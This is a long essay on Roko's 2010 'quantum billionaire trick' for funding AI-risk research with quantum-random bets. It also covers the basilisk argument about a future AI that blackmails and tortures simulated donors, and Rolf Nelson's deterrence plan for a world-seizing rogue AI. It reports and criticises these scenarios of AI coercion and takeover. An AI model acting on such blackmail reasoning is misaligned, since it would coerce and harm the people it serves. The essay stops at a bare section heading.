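# The quantum billionaire trick: Roko's 2010 scheme for funding existential-risk work across quantum branches

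## The altruist's burden and the ideas Roko started from

The quantum billionaire trick is a fundraising plan that a blogger called Roko published on 23 July 2010. He addressed it to people who worry about existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or have its future permanently ruined. They would place bets that depend on quantum events. If every possible outcome of such an event really happens somewhere, one of them becomes very rich in some outcome and pays for work to keep humanity alive. The same post contained the argument known as Roko's basilisk, about a future AI that punishes people who gave too little, which has overshadowed the scheme ever since.

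Roko wrote on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded in 2009. According to LessWrong's own article *Roko’s basilisk*, Yudkowsky's work was about how to specify safe goals for AI systems that surpass humans in intelligence. He hoped for a Friendly AI, the term people used around 2010 for a superintelligent AI that reliably preserves human values. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was funded by donations and aimed to bring about a Friendly AI before someone built a superintelligent AI that didn't preserve those values. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, which mocks nearly everyone else in the story, calls Roko a well-respected and prolific poster and says he was an SIAI intern at the time.

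People in this circle thought a few hundred dollars could affect the survival of the species because they multiplied a tiny change in the probability of extinction by the number of people who would otherwise die. For example, using invented numbers, if a $100 gift lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten million, and only the seven billion or so people then alive counted, it would save 700 lives in expectation. RationalWiki quotes a talk on behalf of SIAI that gave a similar figure, about 800 lives per $100. Such results depend almost entirely on the change in probability, which nobody could measure. Anna Salamon, an SIAI researcher, wrote in 2014 that her estimate was lower than in 2009, "though still high", and that she would not call any particular calculation robust.

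Donors still took the idea seriously. In April 2010 one LessWrong user reported that he worked as a programmer and gave SIAI as much as possible, and that SIAI had told him this was the most leveraged use of his money. That December the institute's appeal, the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, sought donations from readers who wanted the most expected benefit to humanity per dollar. Two major donors promised to match gifts up to $125,000, a small enough total that one programmer's savings mattered.

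### Branches and lottery tickets

The physics comes from Hugh Everett III, who proposed the many-worlds interpretation at Princeton in 1957. A quantum coin could be a device that sends one photon at a half-silvered mirror and reads "heads" if the photon passes through. Before anyone looks, physicists describe the photon with two numbers called amplitudes, *a* for heads and *b* for tails, with |*a*|² + |*b*|² = 1. In the textbook account, one outcome then occurs, heads with probability |*a*|² or tails with probability |*b*|². In the many-worlds interpretation, both occur, and the world divides into two branches, which are histories that no longer interact. The person watching the device becomes two people who see different outcomes.

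The number |*a*|² remains as the branch weight, or measure, of the heads branch, which is its share of the total. For a fair coin, each branch has a weight of one half. Yudkowsky wrote in *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009) that half your measure continues into each branch, and that subjective probability follows measure "for unknown reasons". Ten flips make 1,024 branches (more exactly, groups of branches), each with a weight of 1/1,024, so the total never grows. Roko, in *MWI, copies and probability* (2010), pictured a person as a tree whose limbs get thinner as they fork, so that all the twigs bundled together would be exactly as thick as the trunk.

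Many-worlds is one of several interpretations of quantum mechanics, and plenty of physicists reject it. Yudkowsky thought it was obviously correct, and Roko based his scheme on it.

In a quantum-random bet, a quantum event fixes either the outcome or the choice of ticket, so that winning and losing branches both exist. One had already been run for fun by 2007, when Physics World's *Quantum lottery is your best bet* reported on an online game devised by Jaspal Jutla, a physics student at the University of Southampton. The number of radioactive decays in a sample of caesium-137 determined the winner. Discover's *Play the quantum lottery* repeated Jutla's sales pitch that you are bound to win, or at least one of your future "world-paths" is.

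An ordinary lottery ticket doesn't obviously come with that guarantee. Suppose a lottery has a million numbers, and the organisers have already drawn 482,913 and locked it in a safe. A buyer who doesn't know this picks 000,017. The buyer would put the chance of winning at one in a million only because they don't know the result. Unless the draw depended on a quantum event, the safe contains 482,913 in practically every branch in which this buyer exists, and the ticket loses in all of them. If the buyer instead uses a quantum device to choose the six digits, every number comes up in some branch with a weight of one in a million, so a branch of that weight contains a buyer holding 482,913.

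Commenters on a later LessWrong post, *Lotteries & MWI*, said that a lottery has winning branches if either the choice of ticket or the draw is quantum-random, and that usually neither is. One of them pointed out that Bitcoin gambling sites had the same problem, because their results came from cryptographic hashes, which are unpredictable but deterministic. He suggested using a quantum generator to choose when to bet. Nobody settled whether there are winning branches when numbered balls are drawn from a drum a week after the ticket is bought. One commenter held that the odds in that case come from ignorance about the balls' motion, not from quantum randomness. Another was fairly sure that small differences grow so fast that a coin flip would come out differently a day after two branches part. If that is right, ordinary tickets bought well before the draw also have winning branches, though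 nobody has worked out their weights. Using a quantum device removes this doubt but doesn't change the odds.

Roko had made the same distinction a month before his scheme. He wrote that a "random" event is either pseudorandom, like a distant digit of pi, or a copying event in which all the outcomes happen. He had also decided that the copies matter. In June 2010 he ran a poll, *What value extra copies*, which asked readers how much they valued extra copies of themselves that they could never interact with, and the overwhelming answer was very little. In his reply on 25 June, *MWI, copies and probability*, he described a grenade with a quantum detonator that kills you in one branch and leaves you with $100 in the other. If you place no value on copies, your surviving copy should be grateful for the money and ask for another grenade. Most people would call the police instead, and Roko concluded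 that, if the world really does branch, we have strong reason to care what happens to our copies.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and regular commenter, described three intuitions that cannot all hold: that we value copies of ourselves in other branches, that we do not value copies who are far away in space, and that we ought to treat both alike. He read Roko as giving up the second. Someone who does so cares about copies wherever they are, and therefore has reason to welcome a good outcome in another branch. Roko's scheme requires only slightly broader concern, since its payoff is the survival of everyone in the winning branch rather than the comfort of one's own copy.

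### Why altruists pay twice

Roko described the problem his scheme was meant to solve in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, posted on 22 July 2010, the day before the scheme. The burden is what someone loses, personally and socially, by giving heavily to causes that help everyone a little.

Roko started from markets, where people do useful things for strangers because strangers pay them. Charity lacks this incentive, since someone who reduces the risk of extinction isn't paid by the people who go on living. Economists had long known about the general problem. *Let George Do It*, a paper on volunteering, quotes Mancur Olson's 1965 conclusion that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of providing enough of any good that all its members share. Human survival is such a good, and the group that shares it is all of humanity.

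Roko next borrowed from public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats political actors as self-interested. Its stock example is a tariff that earns a few producers a great deal and costs each shopper pennies, so the producers lobby hard and the shoppers don't notice. Roko reversed the example with a big gift to an efficient charity, which takes a lot from a few people (partner, children, friends) and gives a tiny benefit to each of billions. If a donor gives away $10,000 and the money does a thousand times as much good as it would have done at home, the family loses $10,000 and each of seven billion people gains the equivalent of about a seventh of a cent.

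So the few have a reason to push back, while the billions have no reason to thank the donor. Friends decide the donor is strange, and potential partners keep away because they are thinking of their own future children. The donor also loses status, both from having less to spend on visible luxuries and because the most efficient charities are, in Roko's view, also the weirdest.

One step in Roko's argument is weaker than he allowed. Producers lobby because lobbying gets them the tariff, but a partner who leaves does not get the donated money back. Retaliation therefore benefits the partner only if the threat of it changes what the donor does. Roko fell back on reciprocity, the idea that people who receive less from someone will give less in return. That is plausible, but it has little to do with public choice.

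Roko had little evidence, and he partly admitted this. He described someone "vitally important in the existential risks movement" whose partner had pressed them to be less involved, and he asked readers not to guess who it was. RationalWiki retells this as partners threatening to leave SIAI donors over money, then concedes in a footnote that Roko's sentence does not mention money. Roko also described his own worsening relations with his family, pressure from friends, and the sense of being in a cult that comes from believing that only a select few see the danger. These are honest reports, but they concern time and odd beliefs at least as much as donations.

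The published research Roko cited gives weaker support. One finding was that status is linked to happiness through relative income. If so, any large expense would reduce happiness, whether it was a donation or a boat. The other findings came from romantic priming experiments, in which psychologists put people in a romantic frame of mind and watch how they behave. Primed men spent more on conspicuous luxuries and became more helpful when helping let them look heroic or dominant. Primed women helped more in public but not in private. Roko took this to mean that quiet giving to an unfashionable cause is a poor way to attract anyone. He called it only a small amount of evidence, and even that seems too strong, because the studies he described measured what people do to impress potential partners, not how anyone treats a donor. If anything, they suggest that visible generosity is attractive.

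### The replies, and what Roko conceded

Several commenters made that last point from experience. One said that saving children and birds makes a person more attractive. Another said that among the internet marketers he knew, it was almost gauche to have no charity at all. He advised finding a niche, since nobody has to live in a single social circle, and said Roko's complaint sounded like "victim-thinking". He also doubted that altruism had anything to do with the problem, since the people close to you resent whatever takes your attention from them. Roko replied that his conclusion still held: doing what is best for the world is one more thing that makes the people around you like you less, and they will also find it cultish if you support the most efficient charities. Another commenter added that the thesis holds to the extent that people cannot choose their company. That seems right, and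 Roko was complaining mainly about family and partners, who are harder to replace than friends.

Others blamed the choice of cause. One wrote that people who give to a tuberculosis charity are unlikely to have any problem. Roko replied that the best amount to give for the world is nearly everything you have, and that giving this much will leave you worse off even if the charity is respectable. The commenter agreed but said that hardly anyone gives that much.

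A respectable academic post, suggested as an option for researchers, would remove much of the stigma but not the need for money. A commenter observed that nobody thinks Judea Pearl or Daniel Kahneman dangerously weird. Roko replied only that the amount of charity that is best for you still differs from the amount that is best for the world, and that your own best amount might be zero. A commenter who knew the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford gave a better answer. He wrote that university posts bring status and access to grants but require years of work on whatever wins tenure, and that the Oxford institute could stick to its chosen topics because private donors funded it.

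Not everyone agreed that the work needed more money. The commenter who had suggested academia also argued that money does not limit mathematical breakthroughs and that Yudkowsky could have done the same work around a day job. Yudkowsky, visibly insulted, said he could not. Wei Dai said that if he wanted to build a Friendly AI, he would certainly want secure funding for a full-time team. This dispute matters more to the scheme than the talk about partners, because a billionaire donor in another branch could have done little to help if money was not the constraint.

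Roko conceded the most about modest gifts. He had written his post partly against a user called multifoliaterose, who claimed that careful, generous giving makes the giver happier and said this had been his own experience. Roko found this as suspect as a perpetual motion machine, since anyone who wants a warm glow can get it for less money by giving a little and not thinking about how little it does. A defender replied that Roko had left out part of the value of giving to the giver, which he described as the status it brings, plus the good it does, plus the effect on one's character of living by one's values. Another reader said that his donations had never had any such effect on him.

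Roko accepted that someone who gives 5% of disposable income to a conventional charity can do well while doing some good, and he edited the post to say that some points on the trade-off are better than either extreme. He added in the comments that if people working on existential risk could limit themselves to spending 5% of their spare mental energy on it, there would be no problem in his own case or the others he had mentioned. But 5% of an ordinary income does not pay for much research. The next day he posted a scheme meant to turn small stakes into a very large donation.

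## How the scheme was meant to work

Roko titled his post *Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*. Yudkowsky deleted it within hours, but other people had kept copies, two of which Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* cites. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) also quotes the commentator Carl Brown saying that the post survives elsewhere online. Writers who cite the post are usually interested in its punishment argument. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, for example, treats it as an attack on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a Friendly AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer.

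The steps of the scheme come from RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile summary with quoted passages, most of them about punishment. It doesn't give the stake, market or odds, and others have had to guess at such details. When LessWrong put up its own page on the basilisk, Rob Bensinger wrote in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) that he hoped people would now rely less on "speculation or reconstruction". The scheme was Roko's own idea and never a policy of SIAI. Bensinger pointed out that anyone with a few karma points could post on the site, and that other users mostly didn't accept Roko's arguments.

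RationalWiki summarizes the scheme as buying a lottery ticket "because you'll win in some quantum branch". It also calls the scheme a quantum investment strategy, which suggests Roko was thinking of financial bets too. One commenter on *Lotteries & MWI* had seen people suggest foreign exchange options for this purpose, and another remembered a deleted post from 2010 on the same theme.

### What each step was for

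The bettor starts with a stake small enough that nobody at home would miss it, and so has very little to hide, like anyone who buys a lottery ticket. This deals with the most obvious part of the altruist's burden, which is resentment from people who lose money and attention to strangers. Commenters discussed the same difficulty in a LessWrong thread called *Optimal Strategies for Reducing Existential Risk*. One proposed that people who work against existential risk should keep quiet about it if it would get them ostracised. Another answered that partners, parents and close friends eventually find out, and that hiding it erodes trust.

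A small stake also suits people who are partly selfish. A commenter in that thread imagined 1,000 activists who together raise the chance of a good future from 10% to 20%. He estimated that the average activist would improve their own prospects by 1 in 100,000. He seems to have divided by 10,000 people instead of 1,000, so the figure should be 1 in 10,000. His conclusion that self-interest can justify only a small sacrifice still holds, because hardly anyone values their own survival 10,000 times as much as having a nice house and a family.

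Next, a quantum event settles the bet or picks the ticket, so that some branch contains a winner. Roko could then tell himself that a version of him was certainly funding the work, though only in some branch. *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* describes this exchange as a quantum coin flip that replaces uncertainty about whether things go well with certainty that they go well in some branches and badly in others.

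The bettor would firmly commit, before knowing the result, to giving all the winnings to AI research. Otherwise the scheme would only make a few copies of the bettor rich. According to RationalWiki, the commitment was also meant to satisfy the future AI that might punish ungenerous donors. The losing copies could claim credit for the promise even though they had no winnings to give, because they and the winner were the same person when they made it.

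The bettor then loses the bet in nearly every branch and keeps their job, partner and savings. RationalWiki doesn't state this explicitly, but it does say that donors could escape for the price of a lottery ticket. The scheme brings relief because the duty to give away nearly everything passes to a copy who can afford it.

Roko's own theory of families suggests a problem in the winning branch, though, because the partner of someone about to give away a billion dollars has an especially strong reason to object. Keeping 1% would probably solve this, since the family would be $10 million better off than before the bet. The donor would then have to promise to give away most of the winnings rather than all.

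RationalWiki reports that when someone asked Roko in the comments whether he was actually doing all this, he answered "sure". The reply doesn't include what he bet on or how much, and he may not have been serious.

### Twenty doublings

Suppose someone using the scheme bets $1,000 at even money on whether a currency will rise or fall by the end of the day, and after each win bets the whole proceeds again. They would need twenty wins in a row to become a billionaire, which would multiply the original $1,000 by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, to about $1.05 billion.

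A quantum device picks "rise" or "fall" each day. Over twenty days it can produce 1,048,576 different sequences, and exactly one of them will match the currency's movements on all twenty days, whatever those movements are. If the sequences have equal weight, the bettor becomes a billionaire in about one part in 1.05 million of the branch weight. In the rest, the bettor loses $1,000, half of the time on the first day.

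That assumes fair bets. If the bettor has a 49% chance each time, the winning share falls to 0.49²⁰, about one part in 1.57 million. Each bet returns 98 cents on the dollar on average, so twenty in a row return an average of 0.98²⁰ of the stake, or about $668 out of $1,000. The other third goes, on average, to whoever takes the bets.

A single bet at very long odds would waste less, because the house takes its cut only once. A commenter on *Lotteries & MWI* recommended Bitcoin gambling sites, which generally kept less than 2%. One of them had paid out 1,920 bitcoins on a bet of 0.03, a return of 64,000 to one, nearly as much as sixteen doublings would give. State lotteries keep far more, and another commenter reported that his state's lottery kept 40% of its revenue for profits, commissions and running costs.

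The Bitcoin enthusiast considered a modest version in which he would bet 25 bitcoins at ten to one and cash out for $200,000 in one universe out of ten. He couldn't tell whether the idea was great or terrible. Someone reminded him that he would owe tax on the winnings. In the example above, a 40% tax on the final sum would leave about $630 million, unless the winner could deduct the gift. A twenty-first doubling would more than make up for the tax, but it would halve the winning share of branch weight.

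Finding someone to take the bets would be harder. The bettor would have to stake $524 million at even money on the twentieth bet. The payout of 1,920 bitcoins was worth only about $1.5 million at the price the Bitcoin enthusiast assumed, about $800 a coin. Currency markets can absorb far larger sums than a gambling site can, but a $524 million trade might move the price. If it did, the device's choice of "rise" or "fall" would affect the result, and the argument that one sequence must always be right would no longer hold.

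The bettor would also need unusual nerve. Someone who has won nineteen times has $524 million, enough to pay for a great deal of research, and must risk all of it on one more flip. *Fermi paradox and the St. Petersburg paradox* quotes a conversation about this sort of gamble between the economist Tyler Cowen and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The St. Petersburg paradox concerns a game with an infinite average payout in which nearly every player wins little. Cowen asked whether someone who keeps playing ends up with nothing, and Bankman-Fried replied that they might end up with something enormously valuable instead. Roko's bettor is safer because the doubling stops at a target and the most anyone loses is the original $1,000.

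The winner then has to keep the promise. A commenter on *Lotteries & MWI* observed that rich people tend to have or develop more expensive tastes, and a person who made the promise sincerely as a programmer with $1,000 may not want to keep it as a billionaire. If only half of the winners would donate, the scheme is worth half as much. A bettor could avoid this problem by signing the ticket over to SIAI before the draw.

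If the scheme is a good idea, SIAI could place the bets itself. The $125,000 in matching funds for its December 2010 appeal would have needed thirteen doublings to pass a billion dollars. With fair bets, that would have happened in one part in 8,192 of the branch weight, and SIAI would have lost the money in the rest. I doubt that any donor would have been pleased. The scheme looks cheap when one person bets money they would otherwise spend on cinema tickets, but betting donations would take funding away from the work in almost every branch.

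### Counting only the worlds with survivors

The thread on *Optimal Strategies for Reducing Existential Risk* contains a bolder argument for a similar plan. Roko is an obvious candidate for the author, but it isn't certain that he wrote it or that it predates his July post.

The thread also contains a tamer proposal that involves no physics. If about thirty people who want to reduce existential risk agree to cooperate, they should all choose risky careers with high rewards, such as starting companies, because together they can expect to earn more than they would in steady jobs. If each had a 5% chance of making a fortune, there would be about a 79% chance that at least one of them would. This spreads the risk over people in one world, who can all benefit from a single success. Unlike buying a lottery ticket, it takes years of work from each of them.

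The bolder argument relies on anthropic reasoning, which takes into account that people can only observe worlds in which they exist. The commenter imagined a person who pursues a very risky way of making money and commits most of the profit to reducing existential risk. Suppose this person is the only one at all likely to give $1 billion to the cause. Suppose also that the Earth has a 1% chance of surviving the century without the donation and a 60% chance with it. Since the person can only look back on the century if the Earth survived, and survival is much more likely with the donation, they should expect to have succeeded. The commenter thought this could raise the subjective probability of success "from close to zero to close to certainty".

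Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

odds of having won, given survival = (odds of winning beforehand) × (60% ÷ 1%)

So survival multiplies the odds of having become rich by 60. With 1,000 equally weighted branches and a 10% chance of getting rich, the person wins in 100 branches, of which 60 survive, and loses in 900, of which 9 survive. Of the 69 surviving branches, 60 contain a winner, so the probability of being rich rises from 10% to about 87% given survival.

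If the chance of winning is instead one in a million, the person wins in 100 out of 100 million branches, and again 60 of those survive. But 1% of the losing branches also survive, which is almost a million, so a survivor would have about a 6 in 100,000 chance of being a winner. The commenter's claim is therefore right for a promising start-up but wrong for a lottery ticket. At these survival rates, a survivor has even odds of being a winner only if the initial chance of winning is at least 1 in 61. For a one-in-a-million bet to reach even odds, survival would have to be about a million times less likely without the donation than with it.

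Survivors may also be alive because the danger was never so great. *Quantum immortality* discusses someone who puts the chance of being wrong about the danger from AI at 10% and the chance of humanity surviving through quantum luck at 1 in 128, and considers which explanation to believe if survival is assured. The same doubt weakens the argument about the donor. If the Earth's chance of surviving without the billion dollars is 10% instead of 1%, survival raises the odds that the donor won by only a factor of six.

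The scheme also has a problem with timing. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* describes a game of quantum Russian roulette, which Euan Squires discussed in 1994. A quantum measurement either kills the player instantly or does nothing, so the player can only ever observe survival and, on this view, should always expect it. But a donor whose investment fails is still alive to see the loss, and the catastrophe may be decades away. Even if the argument is correct about what a survivor at the end of the century should believe, it gives the donor no reason to expect to win when the bet is settled.

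### The objection, and the reply

One reader asked why you shouldn't then condition directly on the successful outcome, and said it was confused to base decisions on this reasoning. If you may leave out the branches in which you die, you could also leave out the branches in which you lose, which would make every lottery ticket a sure winner.

This objection seems right to me, and the commenter's figures show why. The decision should depend on how much the gamble raises the overall chance of survival. A 10% chance of getting rich raises it from 1% to 6.9%, but a one-in-a-million chance raises it only to about 1.00006%. If the bet is fair and turns $1,000 into $1 billion, donating the $1,000 directly would raise the chance of survival by the same amount, assuming every dollar of the billion does equal good.

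The gamble does better than the donation only if large sums do more good per dollar than small ones. A commenter on *Lotteries & MWI* argued that they often do, because many projects have a minimum cost and "a lot or none is better than some". If $1,000 alone achieves nothing and a billion dollars pays for a complete research programme, a tiny chance of the billion is worth more than the $1,000. But SIAI was asking for small gifts at the time and could presumably use them.

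The commenter who replied in the thread blamed the confusion on a naive belief that there is always one well-defined future person who is "me", and didn't dispute the arithmetic. If a catastrophe kills everyone with probability *p*, the ratio of branches that contain you afterwards to branches that don't is (1 − *p*) to *p*. Even when *p* is close to 1, there are so many branches that an enormous number of your copies survive. You then have to decide what counts as a good outcome. You could try to make *p* as small as possible, or ignore *p* and try to make life as good as possible in the surviving branches. The commenter preferred to give some weight to both, with extra emphasis on quality of life.

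That choice matters for a scheme to prevent extinction. Someone who cares only about the quality of life in surviving branches has no reason to spend the billion dollars on saving more of them. A person who wants more branches to survive has a reason to donate but must count the branches that die as losses, so the bet is no better than any other one-in-a-million bet.

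## The punishment argument in the same post, and its deletion

In the same post, Roko offered donors a way out of the altruist's burden. He also suggested that the Friendly AI they were funding might punish them for having given too little.

Roko was thinking of an AI built to carry out coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the goal Yudkowsky had proposed for a Friendly AI. Such an AI would wish it had existed sooner, because it could have saved many of the more than 150,000 people who die every day. Although it couldn't go back and hurry its builders, it could follow a policy of punishing anyone who knew about existential risk and gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing it. If people today worked out that a future AI would have this policy, some of them would give more, and the AI would arrive earlier.

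Many of the offenders would be dead by then. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the AI would therefore simulate them, first to predict what they would do and then to punish them for it. This would frighten only someone who believes, as Yudkowsky did, that an accurate simulation of them is them.

In Roko's argument, the danger fell on donors who cared about existential risk but wanted to keep a normal life, not on people who had never heard of the problem. He guessed that the AI might punish "the least generous half" of these donors. He added that anyone who gave more out of fear of the punishment became more likely to be punished, because such a threat can influence only people who think about it.

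Parts of Roko's argument came from other people. In March 2010 Stuart Armstrong wrote on LessWrong about "acausal blackmail", after Yudkowsky described his decision theory at an SIAI workshop. A man who had roomed with Roko in Oxford later wrote that Roko's post drew on garbled versions of his own work at the Future of Humanity Institute.

### How a later agent might influence an earlier one

The argument grew out of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Players who follow causal decision theory judge an act by what it causes, so both defect and get $1 each.

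Now suppose a player faces an exact copy of himself. Both will make the same move, so the only possible results are $10 each and $1 each. Under causal decision theory, he should still defect, because his move doesn't cause his copy's. Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory to fix this. An agent who follows it takes into account that anyone who models its reasoning accurately will reach the same answer. Two such agents could cooperate without communicating, if each knew enough about the other. LessWrong users call this acausal trade.

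Roko's argument replaces the offer with a threat and separates the players in time. Bob is a program that someone will run after Alice's death. If she left him a large sum, he will do things she would like, and if she didn't, he will do things she would hate. Alice has read Bob's code and is certain that he will exist.

In Roko's argument, Alice is the donor and Bob is the CEV-based AI. If Bob follows causal decision theory, Alice can ignore him. By the time he runs, she has either paid or not, and punishing her would use up resources without changing that. Alice can see from his code that he reasons this way. If Bob follows timeless decision theory, he may reason that Alice made her choice by working out what he would do, so he gets paid if he is disposed to punish. The threat then seems to work even though nothing travels back in time.

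### Would the AI accept a lottery ticket?

By RationalWiki's account, Roko thought that a lottery ticket and a firm promise to donate the winnings would satisfy this AI.

It is hard to see why the AI would agree, since the purpose of its threat is to bring in money. Suppose a donor with $10,000 of disposable income buys a $2 ticket in a fair lottery, with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $2 million. Averaged over all the branches by weight, a promise to donate the winnings brings in $2, while a full donation brings in $10,000. An AI that accepted tickets would give up nearly everything it could gain from the threat. The donor could match the full donation on average by betting the whole $10,000, but would then be as poor in almost every branch as if they had given the money away.

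The ticket might be worth more than $2 to the AI if large sums do more good per dollar than small ones. But each dollar of the jackpot would have to do 5,000 times as much good to match the donation. An AI in a losing branch would also have to care about what happens in other branches, because the bettor did nothing to bring about the one it exists in. If the AI punished the least generous half, a ticket would protect its buyer only if enough other people gave less.

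### Bargaining with unfriendly AIs

RationalWiki also lists acausal trade with unfriendly AIs in other branches among the parts of the scheme, but doesn't give the terms. Rolf Nelson had worked out a similar bargain, which he called AI deterrence, on his blog in 2007. He wanted a way to influence a rogue AI that humans had no power over. People would publicly commit that any Friendly AI they built would simulate the rogue AI, reward the simulation if it treated humans well and punish it if it didn't. A real rogue AI couldn't be sure it wasn't the simulated one, so it might spare humanity to be safe.

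In Nelson's example, a rogue AI gets a reward of 1 for taking over the world without regard for humans and 0.999 for taking over but leaving people reasonable freedom. If it believes with probability *p* that it is in the simulation, where ruthlessness earns nothing, its expected reward for ruthlessness is 1 − *p*, so sparing people is better when *p* is above 0.001.

Nelson thought the chance of success small but not negligible. He listed several ways the plan could fail, including an AI that destroys the world before it considers simulations, and one whose programmers have given it an axiom that its world is real. His *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) noted that the philosopher Adam Elga had discussed a similar threat against a human villain, Dr. Evil. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson suspected that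 Elga himself would not give in.

Nelson's plan has two advantages over Roko's threat. A superintelligence does the difficult predicting, and the rogue AI doesn't need an unusual decision theory, only doubt about whether it is in a simulation. Radford Neal made the second point about a later LessWrong post, *Could Roko’s basilisk acausally bargain with a paperclip maximizer?*, whose proposal another commenter recognised as close to Nelson's. Only the Friendly AI needs a reason to act that causal decision theory doesn't supply, because it has to run the simulations and give the rewards after it has already won.

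Nelson's example also includes a coin toss that decides whether a brilliant programmer builds a Friendly AI or a merely good programmer builds a rogue AI by mistake. If the coin were quantum, both would happen in different branches, and the Friendly AI could bargain with the rogue AI. Roko's billionaire could then help the losing branches by paying for a Friendly AI that could bargain on their behalf.

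But that Friendly AI would be in a weak position. Suppose, again as an illustration, that it exists in only a millionth of the branch weight and a rogue AI exists in the rest. If the rogue AI counts its possible copies by weight, the Friendly AI would need to run about a thousand simulations to raise *p* to 0.001.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky replied that "an obvious equilibrium" was to accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at blackmail. To see why this might work, suppose Bob gets $1,000 if Alice gives in, and punishing her costs him $10. If Alice would refuse no matter what his code contained, punishing her would only lose him $10. If he can predict this, he has no reason to threaten her.

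Yudkowsky admitted that his theory needed more work before anyone could prove this. It also requires a clear line between a trade and a threat, and Nelson's plan combines the two. A rogue AI that followed Yudkowsky's rule would ignore the punishments. Nelson had listed an AI that refuses to be manipulated as one way his plan could fail.

In 2014 Yudkowsky added that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. An AI would do best if people believed its threat and it never carried it out, so a person would have reason to give in only if they knew the AI well enough to rule out a bluff. This objection does the most damage to Roko's argument, because his readers had no way to read the AI's code as Alice could read Bob's. They couldn't even know what a future blackmailer would want. One commenter imagined two AIs that hate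 each other, each ready to torture anyone who had helped the other.

Yudkowsky also put the probability that a Friendly AI would torture people for not helping to create it at about zero. Torture is contrary to the human values that such an AI is meant to preserve. Roko had anticipated this objection and called the punishment unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian", presumably because a few punished donors matter little compared with 150,000 deaths a day. Yudkowsky answered that if he ever expected a design to behave like that, he would build a different AI. Roko wanted a different AI too, so the two men disagreed less on this point than their quarrel suggests.

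If Yudkowsky was right, donors had no reason to buy a ticket to protect themselves from punishment, and the bet could be worth making only as a way to raise money.

### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky first objected in a furious comment in which he called Roko an idiot. He told readers in capital letters not to think about superintelligences blackmailing them in enough detail to give the superintelligences a motive. According to RationalWiki, he deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours. In his notice, he blamed the post for "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko had reported that someone at SIAI was having terrible nightmares about the idea.

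Yudkowsky then banned the topic from LessWrong until October 2015. Moderators removed comments that broke the ban, including many that argued against the threat. Worried readers therefore lost the best answers to it, and some wrote to RationalWiki's editors for help. In December 2010, one user threatened to email right-wing bloggers every time he saw a post censored, hoping to get a harmful regulation passed and so raise existential risk very slightly. Yudkowsky did not give in, which was consistent with his views on blackmail.

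Roko's former roommate thought that Yudkowsky had meant well and that reading the post was probably bad for most people. But he called the deletion a mistake because it led more people to read about the idea. Yudkowsky later agreed, calling the deletion "a huge mistake".

In 2014 Yudkowsky explained his reaction on Reddit. He was shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, had promptly posted it on the public internet. He wrote that it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about CEV, but he worried that somebody might find a variant that worked. He thought reading about such ideas could do nobody any good, so he saw no reason to leave the post up.

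This mostly fits what he wrote in 2010, when he already doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But he sounded less confident in his deletion notice, where he described the issues under discussion as "hopefully" untrue, an odd word for something he considered obviously false. He may have had the variants in mind, but readers in 2010 couldn't have known that, and many concluded that he believed the argument.

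### What Roko was arguing for

RationalWiki compares the argument to Pascal's wager, the 17th-century case for living as though God exists because the possible reward and punishment are so large, and so treats the threat as a reason to give money to AI research. Rob Bensinger objected in 2015 that this reverses Roko's conclusion. Roko argued that nobody should build a CEV-based AI, because it might torture people who gave too little. When a commenter said such threats would bring a mob with pitchforks to SIAI's gates rather than donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. He proposed replacing CEV with a goal that ruled out punishing people who work on existential risk.

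Bensinger is right about the conclusion, and RationalWiki's own article quotes Roko's proposal to replace CEV. But Bensinger left out the bet. If RationalWiki describes it correctly, Roko was also telling donors how to satisfy the AI in case someone built it anyway, which makes sense only if the threat deserves some weight. He seems to have wanted both to change the AI's design and to protect donors until that happened.

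Roko took the danger seriously. After the deletion he removed all his posts and comments and left the site. He returned briefly in December 2010 to write, as RationalWiki quotes him, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas". He put the probability of harm at about 1 in 500. RationalWiki also reports that in 2020 he compared his argument to Pascal's wager and thought that both fail because a different god or a different AI might punish the people who followed the advice.

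### What people remembered

A LessWrong user gave the argument its present name in early 2011. The name alludes to David Langford's story "BLIT" (1988), in which an image called a basilisk kills people who look at it. It is unclear how many people the argument frightened. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community, 142 of 1,606 respondents (8.8%) reported having felt anxious about it, and another 189 said they had, but only because they worried about everything. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures may not hold for the whole community, and those who felt anxious did not necessarily accept the argument.

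The punishment argument became a curiosity to outsiders. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* (2018) covered it as a joke that had started a celebrity romance. According to Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko had mentioned Musk in the original post. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) describes the idea as basically a meme for mocking LessWrong and summarizes it only as a threat to clone people and torture the clones.

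More serious writers also focused on the threat and on Yudkowsky's moderation, and hardly examined the funding scheme. Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a 2018 scholarly article, treats the argument as implicit religion, meaning a commitment that takes a religious form. Singler's references list Roko's post as "Roko's basilisk/Original Post", the heading on RationalWiki's copy, rather than by his own title, which named the quantum billionaire trick.

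## Does branching make the bet any better? The debate since 2010

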